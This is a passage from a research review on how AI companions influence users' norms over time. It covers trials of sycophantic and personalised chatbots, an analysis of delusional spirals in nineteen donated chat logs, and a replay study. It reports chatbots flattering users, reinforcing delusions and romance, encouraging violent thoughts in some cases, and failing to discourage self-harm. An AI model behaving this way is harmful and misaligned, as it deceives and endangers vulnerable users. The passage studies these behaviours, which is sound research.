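The participants were paid volunteers who talked to an assigned chatbot for a few minutes on a fixed schedule, whereas real users decide when to open the app and can leave. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether reserved chatbots would keep people's interest without payment. Llama-3.1-70B was also much smaller than the leading models of 2025 and far behind those of late 2026, which may be better at holding a person's attention. A month-long trial also couldn't capture a change as slow as Tess's.

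The trial's main limitation for studying joint drift is that the researchers fixed each chatbot's warmth. Kirk and colleagues had described mutual influence between user and chatbot in their earlier paper, but the trial held the chatbot's side constant to measure changes in the user. A chatbot could still respond to what a person wrote, and some had summaries of earlier chats, but the paper does not track whether the chatbots' positions changed over the month. It can therefore show drift only in the user.

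Keeping the companion fixed does help to show how quickly a user adapts. In the earlier worked example, the user closes a quarter of the gap to the companion in each session. If the companion never moves, the user covers 76% of the distance in the first five sessions and 94% in ten. A weekly survey would show most of the change by the first Friday and little afterwards, and the friend-or-tool ratings roughly followed this pattern. This levelling off is little guide to what happens with a companion that keeps moving ahead of its user, because the user would always have further to go.

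The group of about 400 people who used the default model might offer some evidence on this. Without steering, Llama changed its manner when asked almost as readily as the models with written instructions did. Its warmth could therefore have shifted to suit each person over the month, particularly in the half of the group whose chatbot had a memory. Rating its replies each week and comparing them with the same people's answers would show whether its warmth shifted, and whether the model or the user changed first.

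## Trials of flattering and personalised AI advice

Whom people consult about private matters is itself a norm, and it affects how other norms develop. If Tess describes her sister's latest text to a friend, the friend may disagree with her interpretation, but a sycophantic AI companion probably won't. Two randomised trials from 2026 measured this norm directly, one by varying how much a chatbot flattered people and the other by varying what information it had about them.

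### Three chatbots and a group without one

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 American adults and published their analysis plans in advance. In the longest study, which lasted three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants to one of four groups. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o.

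| Group | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Instructed the model to be sycophantic |
| Neutral | Gave no instruction about taking sides, then had a second pass strip out any validating language |
| Challenging | Started from the neutral instructions and added a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws in their reasoning |
| No AI | Gave people only the surveys at the start and end |

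The second pass was needed because the model tends to flatter people without being told to. The neutral chatbot was therefore less validating than the one most people use.

People with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, four a week, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 topics in which someone was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. This is close to Tess's situation, except that each conversation started with no record of earlier ones.

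### What three weeks of flattery changed

Every week, participants rated how likely they were to take a personal matter to their chatbot compared with close friends and family. Sycophancy narrowed the gap by 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect, and people became nearly as likely to ask the sycophantic chatbot as to ask someone close to them. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random member of the sycophantic group would rate the chatbot higher relative to friends and family than a random member of the comparison group would about 55 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

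People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the comparison group, but they did not spend less time with others. A researcher who only counted Tess's hours with friends could therefore miss the change, because she might see them as often as before but stop asking what they think about her family.

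The trial shows how much the groups differed, but it is less clear how much anyone changed. Before the trial, participants answered questions about "an AI chatbot" in general, while in the weekly surveys they answered questions about their own chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues decided the two sets of questions measured different things and left the earlier answers out of their main analysis. The group without AI had no assigned chatbot to rate, so the 0.19 measures the effect of flattery, not of having an AI adviser.

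Sycophancy had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. This was the outcome closest to a lasting disposition, so a change in it would have been stronger evidence of value drift than a change in where people go for advice. The trait can change quickly. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation designed to encourage reflection raised it by 0.41 standard deviations, and the gain was still present after 14 days. Three weeks of flattery may affect the trait less than such a conversation does.

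### Feeling understood as the explanation

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that sycophantic AI makes people feel understood without the effort that takes with another person, so that talking to friends and family seems harder by comparison. Their shorter studies support parts of this account. In one, 391 people asked a chatbot about a situation of their own, and the sycophantic version gave them more of the emotional support and reassurance they would expect from someone close. In another, 592 people had the same kind of conversation and then imagined discussing the situation with the person they would normally ask. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make that person understand.

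The researchers also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In its simplest form:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the effect of the sycophantic chatbot on feeling understood, and *b* is the link between feeling understood and the outcome among people who had the same chatbot. Random assignment prevents confounding of *a* but not of *b*, because people were not randomly assigned to feel understood. Someone whose closest friend is away that week might feel unusually well understood by a chatbot and also expect little from human conversation. That would make *b* larger even if feeling understood had no effect on what people expect from human conversation.

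The mediation results therefore fit the proposed explanation but do not establish it. Zhao and colleagues had slightly better evidence for a similar claim in their trial of two weeks without AI. They estimated that greater social satisfaction accounted for a fall of 0.054 standard deviations in loneliness, and they measured satisfaction a week before final loneliness. That order rules out some alternatives, but a third factor could still have caused both changes. A direct test of the proposed explanation would vary understanding and approval separately, for example with a chatbot that restates a user's position accurately and never endorses it.

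### Whether people want more flattery

In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots for three turns each, with the chatbots labelled A, B and C in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

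Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found nearly the opposite in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The extra sycophancy made people enjoy the chatbot less, find it less useful, and be slightly less willing to use it again.

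The two results may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with a chatbot whose validating language they had removed, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a chatbot that was already fairly flattering. People may want some validation but lose interest when it goes beyond what they are used to. The subject matters too, since someone deciding how to split an investment has less need to feel understood than someone who has fallen out with a friend. And a choice made after three turns reflects a first impression, which Kirk and colleagues found did not predict well how people rate a warm chatbot after a month.

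Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether flattering advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Their ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. More sycophancy weakened this convergence but did not reverse it. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected AI advice to move people further apart.

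Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the information in the reply. Tess might do the same with Otto in January. Her case is harder in one respect, because the chatbot in the experiment could supply facts about an investment problem, while Otto has no information about her sister beyond what Tess has told him.

### Five days with a chatbot that knows the user

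In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Google DeepMind studied personalisation. Their 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included planning a difficult conversation and setting boundaries with someone who drains one's energy.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the AI. The control version kept no information from one day to the next. The memory version received a summary of all the participant's earlier conversations, updated every night. The survey version received a profile that another model had written from a long questionnaire that all participants had completed before the trial. The trial had no group without AI.

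That questionnaire included a short form of Schwartz's inventory of values and some questions about moral judgment. One item asked whether people should stay loyal to relatives who have done something wrong, which is almost exactly what a researcher would want to ask Tess. Akbulut and colleagues used the answers to build the profiles and did not repeat the questions at the end. Five days is a short time for a value to change, but the trial had a baseline, which most studies of chatbots lack.

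### Changes that came with repeated use

Several ratings rose from one day to the next in all three groups. The table gives the average rise per session, in points on each measure's own scale.

| Measure | Rise per session | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Competence of the chatbot | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Usefulness of the chatbot | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Depth or intimacy of the conversation | 0.11 | 0.12 |
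| Willingness to act on its advice | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Participants also became more accepting of AI in personal life. The researchers asked them before and after the trial whether it is acceptable to do various things with AI. Acceptance of seeking advice rose by 0.17 points, of seeking emotional support and care by 0.45, and of having friendships with AI by 0.47. The largest rise, 0.74 points, was for sharing intimate information, which participants had just spent a week doing. These are among the most direct measurements of changing norms in any trial of chatbots.

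Akbulut and colleagues attribute these trends to repeated exposure. That is the most likely explanation, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so they can't separate the effects of exposure from those of answering the same questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The daily topics also started with what makes a healthy relationship and moved on to past hurts, so people may have found the later conversations more intimate because of their subject.

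Willingness to ask other people for advice is the most important outcome here and the hardest to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking acquaintances, friends and experts fell in the control and memory groups. Their coefficients compare comfort with asking each kind of person to comfort with asking the chatbot, adjusted for participants' first answers. The difference for friends was −0.62 points, but a figure like that can arise without any fall in comfort with asking friends. If someone began at 5 for both friends and AI and ended at 5 for friends and 5.6 for AI, the difference would be −0.6.

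The wording of the AI question also changed, as it did in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The first survey asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the last asked about the chatbot the participant had been talking to all week. Participants may have preferred a chatbot they knew to chatbots in general.

### Changes that came from personalisation

The differences between the randomly assigned groups are firmer evidence. People whose chatbot had the survey profile ended the week 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts for advice than the control group (*d* = 0.29). They were also 0.25 points more comfortable asking friends (*d* = 0.25), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction. Memory had no significant effect on either measure. All the groups discussed the same topics, so the topics cannot explain these differences.

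Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a friend and so more easily takes a friend's place. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, people should also have felt closer to the chatbot with memory, but they did not.

Both kinds of personalisation made people slightly less accepting of asking AI for advice than the control group (*d* = −0.23 for memory and −0.16 for the survey profile). Both personalised groups also started out less willing to act on the chatbot's advice (*d* = −0.35 and −0.41). Akbulut and colleagues suspect that people disliked a chatbot that seemed to know them too soon. But on the first day the memory version had no memories to use, and it differed from the control version only in being instructed to tailor its replies and match the user's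 tone. Those instructions must account for the memory group's gap on day one, and they may have contributed to its other results too.

Memory did affect how much people revealed. An LLM judge counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in their messages. The count rose by 0.16 a session in the control group and by about 0.25 in the memory group. Yet the memory group did not rate its conversations as deeper or more intimate. They seem not to have noticed the change in their own behaviour, like Sherif's participants in the dark room. The memory group also accepted more of the chatbot's workable suggestions in a creativity task (*d* = 0.17), but no more of its impossible ones.

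### Putting the effects on one scale

The *d* values from the two trials are similar but not comparable. Ibrahim and colleagues divided the effect on advice-seeking by the spread of people's average answers. Akbulut and colleagues divided their effect by the variation left after their statistical model accounted for stable differences between people. This remaining variation is usually smaller, so the same shift gives a larger *d*.

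The effect size for closeness depends heavily on how the change is standardised. Closeness rose by about 0.60 points from the first session to the fifth, which is a *d* of 0.76 as Akbulut and colleagues standardised it. The margins of error they report imply that people's average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Dividing the rise by that standard deviation, as Ibrahim and colleagues would have done, gives about 0.35.

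Even the adjusted figure is larger than the 0.19 for sycophancy, and it was measured over five days rather than three weeks. This doesn't show that exposure influences advice-seeking more, because the 0.35 is a change over time in how close people felt to a chatbot, with no untreated group for comparison, while the 0.19 is a difference between randomly assigned groups in whom they would ask. Both trials suggest that effects on this norm are so small that detecting them requires hundreds of people in each group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. It found no overall effect on human relationships, but a simple comparison of two groups totalling 183 people would detect an effect of 0.19 only about one time in four.

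### Whether the effects would grow, level off or fade

The illustrative figures in the table assume that each conversation adds the same amount to an effect, that a fixed share of the total fades before the next conversation, and that the effect is 0.19 after 12 conversations. Figures for a year assume four conversations a week.

| Share that fades between conversations | After 4 conversations | After 12 | After a year |
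|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.19 | 3.29 |
| 2% | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The same result at three weeks is consistent with anything from no further change to an implausibly large one. The weekly surveys would hardly help to narrow this range, because with about 340 people in a group, the standard error of such an effect is near 0.08, too large to distinguish an effect of 0.06 from one of 0.09 after the first week. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would intensify or plateau.

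Akbulut and colleagues had five readings, but they fitted a straight line to them, so their model could not detect a levelling off. The linear trend can't continue for long, because the control group's average closeness was 4.16 on a seven-point scale and, at 0.15 points a session, would reach the maximum around session 22. There is a small hint of convergence in willingness to act on advice. The group with the survey profile began 0.39 points below the control group and closed about half of that gap by the fifth day, so part of the initial reaction to personalisation was temporary.

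The effects of a single conversation fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI initially shifted political attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, but after 5 to 10 months the shift was only 1.9 points. A companion's user returns before much of the effect can fade, so this result is better evidence of what would happen if Tess stopped than of what happens while she continues. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood by their chatbot as the weeks went by, even when it was warm. If feeling understood is what draws people away from their friends, as has been proposed, that pull should weaken with use too.

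Other evidence points to slower processes that a short trial would miss. When Zhao and colleagues took AI away for two weeks, the difference in how much people socialised grew day by day. Differences in feelings of competence and autonomy appeared only at the follow-up, two weeks after the break ended. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, a year apart. Those who used chatbots more intensively at first were still the heavier users at the end, so for many people exposure continues.

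In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) classified prompts by whether the user wanted the model to supply a judgment or decision on a personal question, rather than information or help thinking it through. In chat histories donated by 52 people, such requests made up a growing share of their personal questions over time. In data from a longitudinal sycophancy study, probably the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with sycophantic or biased models made more of these requests. The donated histories suggest that these requests had not levelled off, but they have no control group, and models improved over the same period, which could make anyone more willing to rely on them.

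Neither trial combined flattery with memory, as companion apps do. Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the history before each conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues gave the chatbot at most four days to remember. The combination could have a stronger effect than either part alone. *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a stored profile of the user made it 45% more likely to agree unduly with that user. A person who reveals more each day to a chatbot with memory also gives it more to agree with. Ibrahim and colleagues could not have seen this increase in flattery because they fixed its level, as Kirk and colleagues had fixed warmth.

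## Nineteen donated chat logs: who influences whom

In the trials of warmth, flattery and memory, researchers decided how the chatbot would behave, so they could measure change only in the user. A chat log records what both parties wrote, in order. With a long enough log, researchers can see who introduced an idea and who repeated it, and test whether one party's messages help predict the other's.

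*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026) analysed logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore et al., 2026) then used the same logs to estimate how strongly the user and the chatbot each influenced the other.

### The people and their conversations

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many participants came through a support group called the Human Line Project, and others had appeared in news stories about delusions and chatbots. Futurism reports that the group had received 350 cases, so the 19 are a small selection of people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them or a relative. Most used a general assistant, but all 19 expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, which makes it an AI companion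 in practice.

The largest log has 121,415 messages and the smallest has 125. Three people account for 57% of all messages, and five people supplied only one conversation each. The median conversation is 14 messages long and the longest is 5,067.

Eleven of the logs have dates, and these cover between 346 and 1,006 days, much longer than any of the trials. Of the 14 people with more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history, so the conversations did not simply get longer over time.

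Moore and colleagues summarise each person's case. One first asked for career advice, later used the chatbot mainly to discuss spiritual life and romance, and ended up planning a wedding with a character it was playing. Another fell in love with a character while writing a screenplay with the chatbot. A third came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and concluded that its employees had to be killed. That person later died by suicide.

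The first two stories resemble a drift in norms, because the user and the companion began to treat as normal something the user had not come for. In the third, a moral conclusion followed from a false belief. But we can't tell from the summaries whether any of these people would have rejected the outcome at the start, because nobody asked them then.

### What the labels show

Moore and colleagues described 28 kinds of content, which they call codes. An LLM judge scored how well each message matched each description on a scale from 0 to 10, and a score at or above a cutoff counted as a match. Five of the codes have parallel versions for users and chatbots.

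| Content of the message | User messages | Chatbot messages |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional thinking | 15.5% | 29.4% |
| Claim or suggestion that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% | 21.2% |
| Mystical or pseudoscientific themes | 19.3% | 41.7% |
| Friendship or partnership with the other party | 21.6% | 10.8% |
| Romantic interest in the other party | 5.8% | 9.1% |

The percentages are averages of each participant's own rate, so the person with 125 messages counts as much as the person with 121,415. The chatbots' messages were almost twice as likely as the users' to contain delusional thinking. This doesn't show that the delusional thinking started with the chatbots, because they may have been elaborating on what users had introduced. Chatbot replies also tend to be longer, which leaves more room for a delusional statement.

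More than 70% of chatbot messages had at least one marker of sycophancy. However, the markers include encouragement (65% of messages) and summaries of what the user had just said (36%), which a good listener also provides. The marker closest to unwarranted flattery, claiming that the user or their ideas have historic or cosmic importance, appeared in 37.5% of messages.

To check the judge, three people independently rated each of 560 messages, 20 for every code. The judge agreed with the majority of them 77.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report a statistic called kappa:

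κ = (*p*(observed) − *p*(chance)) / (1 − *p*(chance))

Given how often the judge and the raters each applied a label, chance would produce about 49% agreement, so κ is (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or 0.57. The raters' κ with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.61. Both figures count as moderate to substantial agreement, and some of the disagreement arises because these codes are hard to define.

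The judge's errors are mostly labels that the human raters did not apply. The judge had already flagged half of the 560 messages, and the other half were random. Among the random ones, the judge applied a label 49 times and the raters' majority 25 times, and they agreed on 19. The frequencies in the table may therefore be too high, though the amount will vary by code. Mehta and colleagues' results depend on the two codes for delusional thinking, where κ was 0.40 for user messages and 0.49 for chatbot messages, each based on just 20 examples.

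### Affection and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also examined which messages came before long stretches of further conversation. For each code, they fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × label + *b*₂ × share of conversation completed

where the label is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if not. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a *b*₁ of 0.7 means that about twice as many messages followed. Romantic interest from either party predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. When the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

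Declared affection may keep people talking. But people who like long conversations may also be more likely to become romantic in them, or affection may take many messages to develop. The equation adjusts for how far through the conversation a message came, but not for who wrote it.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages, but this figure has a similar problem. The baseline is the average across all users' conversations, including those about physics or careers, and romantic messages tend to cluster regardless of who started the romance. To find out who influenced whom, an analysis has to account for what each party had already been writing.

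### A model with four paths of influence

In April 2026, Mehta and colleagues posted a model that does this, and they revised it in October. It uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether each message will be delusional. Influence can run from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the user, and from either one's earlier messages to that one's later messages.

The model works with log-odds. If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, and adding 1 multiplies them by 2.72. With H for the human and C for the chatbot, the two equations are:

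log-odds(H) = α(H) + β(C→H) × *z*(C→H) + β(H→H) × *z*(H→H)

log-odds(C) = α(C) + β(H→C) × *z*(H→C) + β(C→C) × *z*(C→C)

Each α is a baseline, the log-odds of a delusional message when no recent message has been delusional. Each β is the strength of a path. Each *z* is a running total that jumps when a delusional message arrives and then decays:

*z*(new) = e^(−λ) × [*z*(old) + *u*]

For influence between the parties, *u* is the number of delusional messages the other party has sent since this party's last message. For a party's influence on itself, *u* is 1 if its previous message was delusional and 0 otherwise. The influence's half-life, measured in turns by the influenced party, is ln(2)/λ, where λ is the decay rate. Baselines and strengths can differ between participants, but everyone shares the same decay rates. All totals reset to zero when a new conversation starts.

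The table gives the average estimates and how much one delusional message adds to the log-odds on later turns. Each amount is β multiplied by e^(−λ) once for each turn.

| Path | β | Half-life in turns | Next turn | Second turn | Third turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
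| Chatbot to itself | 1.24 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a weaker but longer-lasting influence on users. In their model, the two influences are close in size at the next turn, when a delusional user message adds 0.59 to the chatbot's log-odds and a delusional chatbot message adds 0.53 to the user's. By the second turn, the chatbot's influence is larger. The coefficients, 2.57 for the user's influence and 1.27 for the chatbot's, make the initial difference look bigger than it is, because the running total decays once before it affects anything and so neither coefficient acts at full strength.

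The typical user's chance of writing a delusional message rises from 5.4% to 8.8% right after the chatbot writes one. The typical chatbot's chance rises from 7.2% to 12.2% after the user writes one. These immediate effects are modest and fairly similar.

The estimate for the user's influence on the chatbot is also very uncertain. Mehta and colleagues write that none of the four confidence intervals includes zero, but the one for this path runs from −3.16 to 8.31. The influence also varies widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 3.77. Under the model's bell-shaped distribution, about a quarter of people would have a negative coefficient, meaning that a delusional message from them would make the chatbot less likely to give a delusional reply. The researchers advise caution about this variation because they estimated it from only 19 participants.

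### The chatbot's influence on itself

The coefficients measure the effect of one message. To find how much influence had built up at a typical point in the logs, Mehta and colleagues averaged β × *z* over all messages.

| Path | Average log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Share of messages above 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to itself | 1.08 | 2.9 | 25.8% |
| User to themselves | 0.39 | 1.5 | 2.8% |
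| Chatbot to user | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.8% |
| User to chatbot | 0.25 | 1.3 | 3.5% |

On average, a chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled its odds of writing another delusional message. This influence came in long bursts. It exceeded 2.0 log-odds for about a quarter of messages, which multiplies the odds by more than seven, and was 0.25 log-odds or less for almost half. Once high, it tended to stay high for up to 17 messages, compared with eight for the chatbot's influence on the user and five for the user's influence on the chatbot.

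Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after someone has set it in motion. Their results suggest that a chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with itself matters more than sycophancy, the main focus of most discussions of AI and delusions. They also suggest testing whether a chatbot can recover after sending a harmful message, as well as whether it avoids sending one. If the same applies to norms, Otto might keep calling Tess's decisions healthy boundaries mostly because he has done so before, even when she sounds unsure.

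### Testing the two-way model against a one-way model

The folie à deux hypothesis for chatbots requires influence in both directions. Mehta and colleagues tested this by removing the path from chatbot to user and fitting the model again. They then compared the two versions with a likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood is the probability that a fitted model assigns to the data, and its logarithm was −130,105.75 for the one-way model and −128,601.92 for the two-way model. The test statistic is twice the difference:

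2 × (130,105.75 − 128,601.92) = 3,007.66

The two-way model always fits at least as well because it has three extra quantities to adjust: the average strength of the path, how much that strength varies between people, and the decay rate. If the path had no effect, a statistic above 7.8 would occur only about one time in 20. A value above 3,000 therefore rules out chance as the reason for the better fit.

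Much of the statistic's size comes from the number of messages. Across the roughly 181,000 user messages, the improvement averages 0.0083 per message, so the two-way model made what users wrote about 0.8% more probable on average. A small average gain is expected when most messages are not delusional, but the statistic alone is a poor measure of how much the chatbots changed their users.

### Prediction and cause

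The test establishes what economists call Granger causality. One series of events Granger-causes another if its past helps predict the other's future beyond what the other's own past can predict. The simulated conversations about the missed lunch and the year-long survey of loneliness used the same logic. Because Granger causality is about prediction, a third factor can produce it even if neither party influences the other.

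The subject of the conversation is one such factor. Suppose no message influences any other, and someone has equal numbers of messages in conversations about recipes, where 2% of messages are delusional, and conversations about cosmology, where 60% are. A delusional message almost certainly comes from a cosmology conversation, so the chance that the next one is delusional is 58%, compared with 19% after an ordinary message. The difference is 1.8 log-odds. Mehta and colleagues' model allows for different baselines between people but not between one person's conversations, so some of each party's apparent influence on itself may come from the subject.

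Errors in the labels are another problem. A user might ask whether the number on a receipt could mean something, which the judge would probably not label delusional. If the chatbot replied that the number was a sign and the user agreed, the model would attribute the user's agreement to the chatbot, even though the user had raised the idea. The year-long survey was also open to measurement error because it measured isolation with a single question.

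Role-play makes labelling even harder. The codes for delusional thinking exclude fiction, but Mehta and colleagues noticed that some conversations began as stories or role-play and seemed to become sincere. A study of drift needs to date this transition correctly more than any other part of the process, but the judge has to decide when it happened from a few lines of text.

The sample also includes only people who reported harm, so the logs can't show how often such loops occur or whether heavy users who stayed well had similar conversations. A person's illness or lack of sleep could have driven the messages, which would fit the rival view of chatbot-related delusions.

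*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an experiment by replaying parts of the logs to newer models. It used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 participants. Each model replied to every user message in turn and was always given the original history rather than its own earlier replies. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the study also varied how much of the preceding conversation the model received.

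When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short history and 41.1% of the time with another 350 messages of history. The two figures don't cover exactly the same conversations, because the 41.1% comes only from points in the logs that had 350 earlier messages. In a separate analysis that controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour, an extra 100 messages still raised delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and affectionate ones by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4.

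The replay experiment is better evidence of cause than the fitted model because the researchers chose how much history to include. It shows that a long conversation can change what a chatbot will say, including whether it objects to something dangerous. But the history contains both parties' messages, so the experiment can't separate the chatbot's influence on itself from the user's influence on it. Replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with sober ones while keeping the user's messages would separate the two. The replays also can't show how a user would have responded to a different reply, because the users' messages were fixed.

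### From a few turns to many months

A message's influence has a half-life of less than three turns, which is too short to explain a change over months. Even on the most persistent path, a single message loses 99% of its influence within about 17 turns. The running totals also reset with each new conversation, so the model gives a person's first message in September the same chance of being delusional as their first message in January. The model describes escalation within a conversation, and any longer drift has to come from something the model doesn't include.

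Influence can build up within a single conversation. If every message from both parties were delusional for a while, the typical chatbot's chance of sending another delusional message would rise from 7% to about 90%, and the typical user's from 5% to about 74%. At the average estimates, such a run would gradually end as ordinary messages interrupted it and the accumulated influence fell. But if the chatbot's influence on itself were one standard deviation above average, a rough calculation suggests that its chance would stay around 92% indefinitely, while the user's would fall back to about 19%. So whether a spiral fades or persists may depend on fairly small differences between user-chatbot pairs.

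Stored memory could carry influence from one conversation to the next. When Moore and colleagues replayed the excerpts to GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original logs, it gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. They had picked excerpts in which such replies were common, so a somewhat lower rate was likely on replay. They also suggest that the original chatbots may have had memories from other conversations, which the replays left out.

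Users can carry history from one conversation to the next themselves. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then kept revising it and pasting it into new conversations. A model that resets at every new conversation would treat each of these as having no history.

What happens outside the chat may matter just as much. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* who said they had been through such an episode. Several had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or role-play. Some lost sleep or money, damaged their relationships, or publicised the work they had done with the chatbot. Each of these could make the next conversation worse, but a count of delusional messages doesn't include them. For example, someone who has announced a discovery has more to lose by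 doubting it.

The 11 dated logs could provide a direct test of slow change. Instead of assuming that a person's baseline α stays the same, researchers could let it vary with the date:

α(month *t*) = α(start) + γ × *t*

A positive γ would mean that later conversations tended to start from a more delusional position, after allowing for what happened inside each one. Fitting γ separately for users and chatbots could show whose baseline moved first. With 11 people, the answer would be tentative, and the analysis would have to include the dates of model updates.

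### Recoding the logs for norms

All of this concerns delusions, but a few of the existing codes come closer to measuring values. One code, applied to 18.7% of user messages, marks those in which the user treats the chatbot as a person with rights or moral standing. Its definition also covers any claim that the chatbot has feelings, though, so it mixes a moral judgment with a factual belief.

The codes on violence are closer to norms, because they record whether the chatbot objects. Moore and colleagues identified 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. The chatbot discouraged violence within the next few messages in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. The judge was unreliable on both codes, with a κ of 0.30.

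A study of norms would need new codes that record the position a message takes instead of whether a theme is present. In Tess's case, the judge could record whether each message treats cutting off a relative as acceptable, unacceptable or neither, and how serious the relative's offence was. The same code would have to apply to Tess and Otto so that their positions could go on one scale. Human raters should check far more than 20 messages per code. Showing the judge messages in random order without dates would also help, since signs that a message came late in the relationship might bias the judge toward finding drift.

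Running the judge would be affordable. In the replay study, scoring one model's roughly 6,300 replies cost around $37. At that rate, applying one new code to all 391,562 messages would cost about $2,300.

The harder problem is that people state a norm only when the subject comes up. If Tess didn't mention her family in January, her log would not show what she thought about family at the start. Researchers would have to choose norms that each person discussed both early and late, and compare similar situations, because a harsher judgment in September may be a response to a worse offence. They would also need logs from heavy users who report no harm. Without those, they couldn't tell whether even a clear shift was common to most long relationships with a chatbot.

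Outside researchers can't do this with the data now available to them. Under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026), approved researchers can study 725 short excerpts, which have no dates and no field showing which excerpts come from the same person. The agreement also forbids combining the excerpts with other data in ways that could help identify someone. Moore and colleagues say they can't reliably remove identifying details from longer excerpts. The original team would therefore have to apply the new codes to the full logs itself, or run other researchers' programs on the logs and return only the totals.

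## Claude conversations rated for distorted value judgments

The nineteen donated logs follow individuals for months, but everyone who donated one already believed that a chatbot had done harm. Estimating how often ordinary conversations put people's values at risk requires a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. All came from Claude.ai, the consumer service for Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors worked. Claude is a general assistant, though some people treat it as a companion.

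### Disempowerment and its three parts

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone toward any of these conditions.

The paper's example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Their belief is distorted if an AI assistant convinces them that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. Their value judgment is distorted if they have the facts right but come under pressure during the conversation, without noticing, to rank economic needs above a forest they care about. Their action is distorted if they understand the facts and value the forest, but let the AI write a public comment that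 fails to express their position.

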